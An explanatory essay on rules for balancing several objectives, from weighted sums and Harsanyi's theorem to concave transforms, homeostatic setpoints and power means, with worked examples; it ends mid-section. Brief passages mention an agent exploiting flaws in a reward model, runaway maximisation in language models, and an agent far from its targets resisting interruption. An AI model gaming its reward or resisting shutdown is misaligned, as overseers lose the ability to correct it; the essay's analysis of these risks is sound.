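# Balancing several objectives: from adding them up to protecting the worst-served

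## The question and a small example

Multi-objective decision-making is the study of choices that serve several goals, where usually no option is best for every goal. A traveller may want a journey that is both fast and cheap, and an engineer may want an industrial process that is both safe and cost-efficient. Operations research, economics, moral philosophy and computer science have produced rules for such choices. Some rules add up how well an option does on each goal, so a large gain on one can make up for a loss on another. Others rank options only by how well each does on the goal it serves worst. Many rules lie between these two extremes, and researchers disagree about which an agent should follow.

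### How an agent comes to have several objectives

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a committee or a computer program. It can have several objectives because it acts for several people, each with their own preferences. It can also have them because it acts for one person whose present wishes conflict with those they will predictably have later, or whose stated preferences conflict with their behaviour. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert (2021) describe these cases in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, along with that of an agent that must compromise between different kinds of moral values.

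The "RL" in the paper's title stands for reinforcement learning, a way of training a program in which it acts, receives a number (the reward) that grades the result, and learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. In the multi-objective version, the program receives a separate number for each objective. The paper's own example is a program with the two objectives "make money" and "avoid negative impacts on my environment".

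Developers of language models now face this problem routinely. *One Model for All* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama 2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in which separate models score its replies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) covers a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with two rewards, one for helpfulness and one for safety when the request is potentially harmful. A reply can do well on one objective and badly on another. For example, a full answer to a dangerous question can score well on helpfulness but badly on safety.

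An objective value is a number that measures how well an option serves one objective, and an option's value vector is the list of its objective values. If a reply scores 8 for helpfulness, 3 for harmlessness and 1 for humour, its value vector is (8, 3, 1).

Some comparisons between value vectors need no rule for trading one objective against another. Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, give the example of a buyer who wants a car that is cheap and fast. A BMW costs 50,000 euros and reaches 210 km/h, while a Lincoln costs 60,000 euros and reaches 130 km/h. The buyer can drop the Lincoln because the BMW dominates it, meaning that the BMW is better on at least one objective and no worse on any. In this case it is better on both. The list also has a Volkswagen Beetle at 3,000 euros and 120 km/h and a Ferrari at 100,000 euros and 232 km/h. Dominance can't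 narrow the choice any further, because among the three remaining cars, each cheaper car is also slower.

An option that no available option dominates is called Pareto-optimal, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The Beetle, the BMW and the Ferrari are all Pareto-optimal. If the buyer also cares about length, so is the Lincoln, because at eight metres it is the longest car on the list. Ties aside, adding an objective never removes an option from the Pareto-optimal set and often adds more, so the test tends to rule out fewer options as the number of objectives grows. In reinforcement learning, the options are policies, each of which specifies what to do in every situation. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the Pareto-optimal set of policies can become too large to learn.

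An agent can choose from a set of Pareto-optimal options by using an aggregation rule, a function that turns a value vector into one score. Reinforcement-learning researchers call it a scalarisation function. The simplest is the linear sum, which multiplies each objective value by a fixed weight and adds the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as a way to combine the rewards of a chat model, but notes that helpfulness can then outweigh safety. The guide also describes two stricter methods. A developer can maximise helpfulness subject to a minimum level of safety, or treat safety as a test that the model must pass before helpfulness counts.

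A reader of the 2021 post suggested that an agent maximising a score computed from the value vector really has just one complicated objective. One of the post's authors replied that in their technical work the program learns the value of each action for each objective separately and combines the values only when it selects an action. The reader also named two advantages that remain even if the objection is right: a human can inspect the value vector, and can change the aggregation rule while the system runs. Neither advantage helps anyone decide which rule to use, which is the harder problem.

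### The question as posed in 2021

Smith and colleagues wrote their post after nine months of work on a project that began at AI Safety Camp. One of the open questions they list concerns a spectrum from "linear expected utility", which they explain as summing the values for each objective without transforming them, to "maximizing Pareto optimality of nonlinear utility functions". They ask, "What is the right balance?"

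Both descriptions need some unpacking. Expected utility is a way of valuing gambles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, a utility function assigns a number u(x) to each possible consequence x, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose a lottery has a 50% chance of paying $100, a 30% chance of paying $300 and a 20% chance of paying $200. For someone whose utility equals the dollar amount, its expected utility is 50 + 90 + 40 = 180.

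This sum is over the ways things might turn out, not over objectives, and the formula doesn't specify how u(x) depends on the objectives. An agent could score every consequence by its worst-served objective, take the probability-weighted average of those scores, and still be maximising expected utility in the standard sense. In "linear expected utility", the word "linear" marks one end of the spectrum because it means the agent adds objective values as they stand. "Expected" refers to chance, which raises separate problems.

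The 2021 post describes the other end more loosely. An option is either Pareto optimal or not, so Pareto optimality can't be maximised. By 2023 the same three researchers were describing the compromise as one between linear maximum expected utility and maximin, the rule that picks the option whose lowest objective value is highest. That version gives the spectrum two definite ends, and it fits the rest of the 2021 post, where the researchers favour a rule that magnifies losses more than gains.

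### Both ends respect Pareto

An agent does not give up Pareto optimality as it moves towards the linear sum, although the original wording suggests that it does. A scoring rule is strictly increasing if the score goes up whenever at least one objective value rises and none falls. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes, in defining this class, that linear sums qualify as long as every weight is positive. If such a rule gave its top score to a dominated option, some other available option would be better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest, so it would score higher, which is a contradiction. The top-scoring option is therefore always Pareto-optimal. Helfrich, Herzel and colleagues (2023) prove this in general form in *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* and give the positively weighted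 sum as their example.

Maximin, unlike adding up, can choose a Pareto-dominated option. The minimum is not strictly increasing, because raising a value that is not the lowest does not change the score. Plain maximin therefore ties (5, 5) with (5, 9), and an agent that breaks the tie at random may take (5, 5) even though (5, 9) dominates it. Helfrich and colleagues show that, under rules of this weaker kind, no available option beats the winner on every objective at once, and at least one of the tied winners is Pareto-optimal. The usual repair is leximin, which breaks a tie in the lowest value by comparing the next-lowest, and so on up the vector. Leximin picks (5, 9), and its choice is always Pareto-optimal.

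Multiplying the objective values together has a milder form of the same defect. The product strictly increases with each value when all values are positive, but it is zero whenever any value is zero, so (0, 5) and (0, 9) both score 0.

With leximin in place of plain maximin, both ends of the spectrum pick Pareto-optimal options, and the disagreement is over which one.

### Three options, three rules

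Three options are enough to distinguish the main rules. Each option has a score on each of two objectives, and we assume for now that one unit means the same on both scales.

| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Equal-weight sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 12 | **27** | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

A has the highest equal-weight sum, B the highest product and C the highest minimum. All three are Pareto-optimal because A is best on objective 1, C is best on objective 2, and B beats A on objective 2 and C on objective 1.

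Moving from C to B raises objective 1 by 4 units and lowers objective 2 by 2. Moving from B to A raises objective 1 by 7 and again lowers objective 2 by 2. Both moves increase the sum, so both are worth making under that rule. The product depends on proportional changes. From C to B, objective 1 grows by a factor of 1.8 while objective 2 shrinks by a factor of 0.6, and 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, so the product rises slightly. From B to A, the factors are about 1.78 and 0.33, and the product drops by roughly two fifths. Neither move is acceptable under the minimum, because each lowers a value that is already the lowest or tied for lowest, and no gain on objective 1 could make up for that.

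An obvious response is to keep the sum and put more weight on the neglected objective. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives safety double weight for chat models, on the grounds that harmful content is a much worse failure than a mediocre answer. If objective 2 stands for safety, doubling its weight gives A 18 points and B and C 15 each, so A still wins. C overtakes A only when objective 2 has more than 2.75 times the weight of objective 1. At exactly 2.75 times, A and C tie at 18.75 points and B has 17.25.

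B never wins, whatever the weights. On a graph with one objective on each axis, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and a linear sum never ranks an option in that position first. More generally, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) state in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* that, without suitable convexity assumptions, varying the positive weights need not recover every Pareto-optimal value vector. They prove that the weights nearly always settle the outcome. With two objectives, options with different value vectors can tie for first place at no more than countably many ratios of the weights. On this menu the only such ratio is 2.75, where the choice jumps from one extreme option to the other. Emmerich and Deutz warn of the same tendency towards extremes and call the linear sum problematic for anyone who does not know the shape of the Pareto-optimal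 set in advance.

An agent that chooses B has to value a unit of objective 2 more when there is little of it. Fixed weights rule that out, so changing the weights is different from moving along the spectrum.

There is also more than one way to move from the linear sum to maximin. Emmerich and Deutz present a rule that adds an average of satisfaction scores, the "common interest", to the lowest of those scores, the "minority interest", with a coefficient on each. An agent could move from the linear sum to maximin by steadily shifting weight from the first term to the second. Applied directly to the menu with equal weights inside the average, this rule picks A until the minimum carries 7/15 of the total weight, and C from there on. It skips B because objective 2 is never the higher of the two values here, so the rule amounts to a linear sum with extra weight on objective 2. The product, a different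 kind of rule, does pick B. Choosing a balance therefore means choosing a kind of rule as well as how far to go.

### The main answers

There are three broad views. One is that the agent should add up the objectives, weighted by how much each matters, and accept A if it has the highest total. Supporters of this view can cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. A second view is that further units of any objective should count for less the more of it there already is. Its supporters apply a concave transform, a function that rises ever more slowly, to each objective value before summing. They choose B or C, depending on how sharply the function bends.

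Other writers doubt that the objectives can be measured on a common scale, which either sum would require. They rank objectives by priority, set thresholds that an option must reach, or leave some pairs of options unranked. An agent that requires at least 3 units of objective 2 and then maximises objective 1 chooses B, without needing an exchange rate between the two. In the discussion under the 2021 post, one of its authors said that strict priority ordering is truly multi-objective because it involves no aggregation, but that it becomes unwieldy with many objectives.

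The menu is not enough to choose between these views, because it leaves out most of what they disagree about. Its outcomes are certain and arrive all at once, whereas a real agent faces chance and time, and has to decide whether good results on some occasions can make up for a bad result on another. The units and zero point of its numbers are also already fixed, and under some rules, changing them changes which option is chosen. How agents behave under each rule has to be tested by experiment. Finally, every objective value in the menu is correct by assumption, but in practice a reward model may measure helpfulness or safety badly, and an agent that pursues the measure hard enough may find the places where it is wrong.

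## The case for adding objectives up

The main argument for the linear sum is a theorem Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi had in mind an observer who ranks social policies on behalf of a group of people, but the mathematics also applies to a single agent with several objectives, with each objective taking the place of a person. Below, "party" means either a person or an objective.

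### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 100%. Harsanyi's premises are these:

- Each party's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, which belongs to the observer or the agent, obeys them too.
- Whenever every party is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall ranking puts them level. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

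The axioms require a ranking to cover every pair of lotteries, to contain no cycles, and not to jump when probabilities change slightly. Under another axiom, independence, someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a 50% chance of tea to a 50% chance of coffee, if the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose ranking obeys the axioms acts as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The ranking determines that function except for its unit and zero point.

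Let v₁ to vₙ be the utility functions of the parties and v the utility function behind the overall ranking. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the result as follows. There are numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that

v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b

The overall score is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Some weights could be zero or negative, but they can all be chosen to be positive if the overall ranking also favours every lottery that some party prefers and no party opposes. The theorem does not determine the sizes of the weights, which depend on the units of the utilities. Putting the utilities on a common scale is a separate problem.

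### Why the score has to be linear

Every lottery gives each party some expected utility, and these numbers together form a vector. With two parties, the vector is a point on a graph. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each party's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities from the two, so the new point lies halfway between the old ones. A biased coin can give any other point on the straight line between them. The set of achievable points is therefore convex, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its points.

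If two lotteries share a point, every party is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference they must have the same overall score. The overall score can therefore depend only on the point.

The overall ranking also obeys the axioms, so the score of a coin toss between two options is the average of their scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities. The score therefore changes at a constant rate along every straight line in the set. On a convex set, only a weighted sum plus a constant does this.

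The menu from the previous section shows how other rules fail. Suppose its numbers are utilities. A fair coin toss between A = (16, 1) and C = (5, 5) has expected values of (10.5, 3). The equal-weight sum gives A 17 points, C 10 and the toss 13.5, which is halfway between them. The product gives A 16 points and C 25, but it gives the toss 31.5. An agent that applies the product to expected values would therefore prefer the toss to having either A or C for certain, which the independence axiom forbids.

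### One agent with several values

Harsanyi assumed that the overall ranking obeys the axioms. People often don't obey them, and an agent torn between several values may have no settled overall ranking. *A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 forum post, gives such an agent a reason to adopt a linear sum anyway. The post credits Stuart Armstrong with an earlier version of the argument.

The agent in the post has a list of things it cares about, such as its own welfare, its family's welfare and the survival of human civilisation. Each of these has a numerical measure. When only one of them is at stake, the agent wants to maximise the expected value of that measure. The agent chooses a policy for its whole life, and it may choose at random between policies at the outset, so the set of achievable expected-value vectors is again convex. Under these conditions, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

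c₁E[v₁] + c₂E[v₂] + … + cₙE[vₙ]

for some constants c₁ to cₙ, none of them negative and at least one of them positive. Here E[v₁] is the expected value of the first measure, and so on.

The proof is geometric. No achievable point is better on every value than the point for a Pareto-optimal policy. The points that would be better form a convex region that does not overlap the convex set of achievable points, so a flat boundary (a line for two values, a plane for three) can separate them. The tilt of this boundary gives the constants. None can be negative, because a large enough gain on that value alone would then move a point from the better region across the boundary. *Proof of fungibility theorem*, the post's appendix, notes that the argument needs a finite list of values and that a Pareto-optimal policy might not exist, although one does if the achievable set is closed and bounded.

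The previous section showed that maximising any sum with positive weights leads to a Pareto-optimal choice. This theorem shows that the converse also holds, apart from cases where a weight is zero. If an agent's policy maximises no such sum, another policy would give the agent more of something it values and no less of anything else. This result depends largely on the freedom to randomise. No linear sum selects B = (9, 3) from the menu, but a coin toss between A and C beats it on average, with (10.5, 3). One way the rules differ in handling chance is whether they treat an average over a coin toss as an adequate substitute for a sure outcome.

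### One exchange rate for every decision

The ratio of two weights sets the rate at which the agent trades one objective for the other. If objective 2 has three times the weight of objective 1, the agent gives up a unit of objective 2 only if it gains more than three units of objective 1, and it uses the same rate in every decision. The post's example is that an hour of a person's time should be worth a definite number of dollars to them.

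An agent that doesn't trade objectives at a fixed rate can end up with less of one and no more of the other. Suppose an agent chooses first between C and B, then between B and A, and its results add up across the two decisions. If it maximizes the product each time, it picks B twice, for a total of (18, 6). Picking C and then A would have given it (21, 6), which is three more units of objective 1 and the same amount of objective 2. The agent gave up two units of objective 2 to gain four of objective 1 in the first decision, but refused to give up two to gain seven in the second. Any agent that values a unit of objective 2 at between 2 and 3.5 units of objective 1 picks C and A.

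Commenters under the post objected that this doesn't require anyone to use a linear sum. An agent can apply its nonlinear rule once, to the whole plan, instead of to each decision. In the example, the product of the totals is 126 for C and A and 108 for B twice, and neither of the other two plans exceeds 112. An agent that multiplies totals therefore also makes the efficient choice. Some fixed weights would have led to the same plan, but the agent didn't need them to find it, and with other options the matching weights would have been different. One commenter concluded that Pareto optimality alone cannot show that an agent should maximise a weighted sum rather than follow some other procedure.

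The objection is sound, but the nonlinear agent needs harder planning to achieve its efficiency. It has to consider all its decisions together, because the worth of another unit of objective 1 depends on how much of objective 2 it will collect elsewhere. With a linear sum, the best plan is to make the best choice in each separate decision. When one decision affects the next, a developer can still combine the rewards into a single number at every step and train the program with an ordinary single-objective algorithm. Such algorithms rely on the fact that the best way to continue does not depend on the reward already collected. Perhaps for this reason, according to Smith and colleagues, research up to 2021 on low-impact agents, which pursue a goal while trying to change little else, had typically used linear sums.

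Trading objectives off at a constant rate also produces one-sided choices. *A fungibility theorem* concludes that donors have good reason not to split their gifts among charities. If a gift is too small to change how much good the next dollar does at each charity, all of it should go to the charity where a dollar does the most good.

### Diminishing returns inside the utilities

Defenders of the linear sum can account for diminishing returns by changing what they add. A first loaf of bread does more for a hungry person than a hundredth, so a rule that counts loaves seems crude, and critics often use this to argue against adding. Defenders can reply that the number of loaves is a poor measure of utility, and that the agent should correct the measure and keep adding.

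Suppose the numbers on the menu count physical units, and tripling the amount of either objective is always worth the same. The right utility is then the natural logarithm of the number of units. A scores 2.77 + 0 = 2.77, B scores 2.20 + 1.10 = 3.30, and C scores 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.22. B wins, as it does under the product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. So the agent that seemed to multiply objectives was adding utilities that measure value more accurately than the raw units do. The same holds for any rule that applies a concave transform to each objective and then sums.

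This is the best reply supporters of the linear sum have, and it removes much of the apparent disagreement. It does not cover maximin, however, because no sum of separate utilities for the two objectives ranks options the way the minimum does. The minimum ties (5, 5) with (9, 5), so a matching sum would have to give 5 and 9 units of objective 1 the same utility. That sum would then also tie (5, 9) with (9, 9), but the minimum ranks (9, 9) higher.

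Part of the remaining dispute over the other concave rules is whether the raw values are already utilities. If they count loaves or dollars, a concave transform may just convert them into utilities. If they already measure how much good each outcome does, the transform discounts large gains a second time. Some philosophers, called prioritarians, defend that second discount. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* describes them as adding up a concave transform of each person's well-being instead of the well-being itself. On their view, a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

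The other part is whether a transform may be applied to expectations. Suppose one option gives either 0 or 16 units of an objective on a coin toss, another gives 5 units for certain, and the transform is the square root. The certain option scores about 2.24. If we transform each outcome before averaging, the coin toss scores (0 + 4)/2 = 2, which is worse. If we average first, it scores the square root of 8, about 2.83, which is better. Harsanyi's premises permit transforming outcomes, since that only redefines the utility. They rule out adding up transformed expectations, which causes the same problem as the product did with the toss between A and C. In 2021, Smith and colleagues left open whether a program should transform the reward at each step or its Q-values, which are its learned estimates of the total reward to expect from each action. One of them said in the discussion that both are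 valid but lead to different behaviour.

### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Harsanyi offered the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The early utilitarians had not justified adding up well-being. Greaves points out that Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on each person, but gave no argument for summing them rather than combining them some other way.

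The economist Amartya Sen replied that Harsanyi had not filled the gap. The utilities in the theorem describe choices between lotteries, and nothing guarantees that they also measure how well someone's life is going. In Sen's view the theorem establishes "only linearity". For example, a person who is indifferent between a sure welfare level of 25 and a coin toss between 0 and 100 might have a utility equal to the square root of welfare, since the square root of 25 is 5 and the average of 0 and 10 is also 5. If everyone is like this and has equal weight, Harsanyi's sum is linear in utility but strongly concave in welfare. It ranks two people at 25 each as equally good as one at 100 and the other at 0, although total welfare is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second.

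The economist John Weymark made a related argument. The axioms concern only the order in which someone ranks lotteries, and any increasing transform of a utility function describes the same order. If the observer uses transformed functions, the overall formula is no longer a plain sum. Weymark concluded that the formula's additive form has no significance, because describing people by expected-utility numbers is an arbitrary choice.

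Harsanyi found the objection hard to take seriously. He argued that if Sen agreed that policy should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, then refusing to call them welfare was a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right not to be moved by it, and compares well-being to the size of cubic packages. If someone says that one package is twice as big as another, they could mean its side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. What it means for one gain in well-being to be twice another may have been just as unsettled before decision theory existed. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to settle it by adopting the lottery-based scale. Greaves holds this view of the word's meaning tentatively, and grants that the theorem supports only a weighted sum, in which some people's well-being may count for more than others'.

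Fleurbaey and Mongin give a more formal answer. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, measured independently of any lottery. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must follow a weighted sum of the lottery-based utilities, but for sure outcomes it must also follow total welfare. When the possible outcomes are varied enough, it can do both only if each person's welfare and utility are the same quantity, up to the choice of unit and zero point.

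The square-root example shows why. For two people, a utilitarian ranks the welfare levels (100, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50) equally because they have the same total. Under a weighted sum of square roots, the first two tie only if the weights are equal. But with weights of 1, they score 10 each and (50, 50) scores about 14.1. No weighted sum of square roots therefore matches the utilitarian ranking, so that ranking cannot meet Harsanyi's premises if each person's utility is the square root of their welfare.

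This answers Sen for anyone who already accepts that a utilitarian should satisfy those premises under risk, but a prioritarian has no reason to accept it. Fleurbaey and Mongin leave room for critics who reject the premises directly, for instance because of Peter Diamond's argument that a fair coin toss can be better than either outcome.

Sen's point matters in practice for an agent with several objectives, whatever "well-being" means. A developer who scores safety from 0 to 10 usually fixes the scale before thinking about gambles, so the scale doesn't settle whether a sure 5 is as good as an even chance of 0 or 10. If it isn't, the scores are not utilities in Harsanyi's sense, and the theorem does not support adding them.

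### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities. If they disagree, an agent that gives their objectives fixed weights can leave every party worse off in that party's own estimation. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives this result, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates it with an example about a cake.

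Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each has a utility of 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot could maximise a sum of their utilities with fixed weights, or it could give the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour.

| Robot's rule | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
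|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, Alice's share below 1/3 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed weights, Alice's share between 1/3 and 2/3 | Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed weights, Alice's share above 2/3 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Bet on the colour | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |

Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet, so both prefer it to an equal split, but no fixed weights produce it. If Alice has exactly 1/3 of the weight, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, but Alice expects at most 20 however it breaks the tie.

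Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must evaluate each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs, and must shift its weights as it learns. Each party's weight is proportional to its starting weight multiplied by the probability that the party had given to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Alice's share of the weight is then 90%, which is above 2/3, so she gets the cake. Had they been only 60% sure of their predictions, Alice's share would have risen to 60% and the robot would still have split the cake. Both would have preferred this, since a bet would have been worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them, less than the 20 from a split.

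Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built an agent of this kind and ran it on a small grid. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the second party's relative weight by 0.8. After eight moves, that weight had fallen to about 17% of its starting level, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party, which had ruled out failure, immediately dropped to zero weight, and the agent went to goal 2.

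Desai and colleagues also simulated the losing party's expected reward at each stage. In the world without failures, the second party's fell sharply once the agent turned away from goal 2. They worry that a party in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation.

Such bets are also of doubtful benefit to the parties. Whatever the colour of the cake, the bet produces a total utility of 30, compared with 40 for the split. Alice and Bob both accept the bet only because each expects to win, and they cannot both be right about the odds. Greaves cites a relevant argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference. On that view, unanimous approval counts for less when it rests on conflicting beliefs, and Critch's result is as much a reason to question the Pareto condition as to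 shift the weights.

An agent with several objectives and one set of beliefs can keep its weights fixed. Critch and Russell show that Harsanyi's formula is the special case in which all parties have the same beliefs. Such parties assign the same probability to every observation, so their relative weights never change. However, an addendum to *A fungibility theorem* acknowledges that which weights would improve on an agent's present policy depends on its beliefs, and that it is unclear whether the agent should use its current or earlier beliefs.

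### When the premises hold only roughly

A real agent may not respect unanimity perfectly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately when the departures are small. Suppose the overall score of x is at most ε below that of y whenever every party finds x at least as good as y. Then some weighted sum, with no negative weights, is within ε/2 of the overall score for every option. In well-behaved cases, the distance to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation.

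One of Nascimento's examples has three outcomes and two parties. Party 1 wants only outcome 1, and party 2 wants anything except outcome 1, so both are indifferent between outcomes 2 and 3. Suppose the overall score is 0 for outcome 1, 0.9 for outcome 2 and 1 for outcome 3. Pareto indifference requires outcomes 2 and 3 to score the same, so the overall score violates it by 0.1. Multiplying party 2's utility by 0.9 and adding 0.05 gives scores of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, each off by 0.05. If outcome 2 scored 0 instead, the violation would be as large as the whole range of scores, and no weighted sum would fit the overall scores better than a constant.

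Nascimento relaxes only the Pareto condition and keeps the expected-utility axioms exact. An agent that adds up concave transforms of expected values fully satisfies the Pareto condition but violates independence, one of those axioms, so the result doesn't limit how far such an agent can depart from a linear sum.

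## The case for diminishing returns on every objective

Supporters of a concave transform object that a linear sum lets an agent offset complete failure on one objective with a surplus on another. They want each further unit of an objective to count for less, so that the agent turns to whatever it has neglected. Their reasons concern needs, losses and fairness. They have also proposed several families of rules, which choose differently among the options A = (16, 1), B = (9, 3) and C = (5, 5).

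### Needs that don't replace each other

Economists call two goods perfect substitutes if a fixed amount of one always makes up for losing a unit of the other, however much of each a person has. For example, two five-dollar notes can always replace a ten-dollar note. The linear sum treats every pair of objectives as perfect substitutes. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* notes that most research assumes either that there is a single objective or that a simple linear combination is adequate, and that this may oversimplify the problem.

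Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, objects that eating twice the normal amount doesn't compensate for having nothing to drink. Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, make a similar point about curiosity. Developers often add a reward for visiting unfamiliar places to the reward for a learning agent's main task. A drone trained this way might run out of battery while looking for new charging stations, because points for exploring can make up for points lost by not staying charged. In their simulations, agents using the summed reward explored too much and took needless risks.

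A fixed exchange rate also pushes an agent to extremes, as with the donor who gives everything to one charity. Suppose an agent has ten hours, and each hour adds either 3 units to objective 1 or 2 units to objective 2. An agent that maximises an equal-weight sum spends all ten hours on objective 1 and ends with (30, 0). If the rates are swapped, it moves all ten hours to objective 2. An agent that maximises the product splits its time evenly in both cases, ending with (15, 10) or (10, 15).

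### Bounded and unbounded objectives

Pihlakas argues that many needs have a best level, and that going above or below it does harm. Body temperature is an example, and biologists call the process that keeps it steady homeostasis. Objectives of this kind are bounded, but others, such as money or protection against future risks, are unbounded because more is always possible. Economists usually assume that unbounded goods have diminishing returns.

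For bounded objectives, Pihlakas suggests a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target, or setpoint. If x₁ to xₙ are the actual levels, s₁ to sₙ the setpoints and w₁ to wₙ the weights, the score is

−[w₁(x₁ − s₁)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − sₙ)²]

Suppose the setpoint is 10 units for both food and drink, and both weights are 1. The amounts (20, 0) and (10, 10) have the same sum, but under the squared penalty (20, 0) scores −200 and (10, 10) scores 0. Even (7, 7), which totals only 14 units, scores −18. Squaring also penalizes one large miss more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Missing one target by 6 gives a penalty of 36, while missing three targets by 2 each gives a penalty of 12.

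An agent with only bounded objectives can finish its work. If its task is to make 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and then stops, whereas an agent that maximises the number of paperclips always has a reason to make more. Pihlakas also expects bounded agents to be easier to correct or switch off, since an agent that has met its targets has little reason to resist new ones. That is plausible once the targets are met, but the argument is weaker while the agent is still far from them, because it then has more to lose from an interruption.

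*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents test tasks built around these ideas. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports that language models can also show runaway maximisation on tasks of this type.

A supporter of the linear sum can accept the homeostasis argument, because the penalty formula is still a weighted sum. It adds squared distances instead of raw amounts. Prioritarians also defend a second discount, which needs a further argument.

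### Losses and fairness

One such argument appeals to loss aversion, the tendency to care more about a loss than about a gain of the same size. In the 2021 post, Smith and colleagues wanted an agent that would put avoiding "moral losses" ahead of seeking "moral gains", but could still act when every option involved a trade-off. Their workshop paper of the same year, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas), gives a reason for this caution. If each objective stands for a moral theory that has some chance of being correct, an action that is terrible according to one theory might really be terrible. An agent can limit that risk by avoiding very bad scores on any theory.

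This is a better reason than human loss aversion, which describes how people choose but doesn't show that an agent should choose the same way. Still, it doesn't prove that the transform should be concave. An agent could instead multiply each theory's score by the probability that the theory is correct and add the results, so a concave transform is more cautious than uncertainty alone requires.

Fairness matters when the objectives belong to different people. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for a fair rule. It should prefer an option that is better for someone and worse for no one, and it should ignore who receives which value. It should also satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving some value from a better-off person to a worse-off one improves the outcome, as long as the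 amount moved is smaller than the gap between them.

The equal-weight sum meets the first two conditions but not the third. Moving 2 units from the first person to the second in B changes (9, 3) to (7, 5), which leaves the sum at 12 but raises the product from 27 to 35. Any rule that applies the same strictly concave function to each objective and adds the results also ranks (7, 5) higher. The function rises more steeply at low values, so the person with 3 units gains more on the transformed scale than the person with 9 loses.

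Maximin protects the worst-off more strongly, but Siddique and colleagues object that it often gives inefficient results because it considers only the lowest value. The workshop paper adds that an agent with dozens of objectives will rarely find an action that harms none of them, so if doing nothing scores zero on every objective, maximin will usually choose to do nothing. The paper proposes a soft maximin instead, which favours the lowest value strongly but not absolutely. Such a rule needs a setting for how strong that preference is, and two families of rules provide one.

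### Power means

For positive objective values x₁ to xₙ, the power mean with parameter p is

((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks options as the equal-weight sum does. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the power mean approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product. As p goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, call these three cases utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare. They also note that power means are the only rules that satisfy a certain set of axioms. One axiom is that the order of the objectives doesn't matter, and another concerns independence from the scale of measurement.

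The menu gives these scores:

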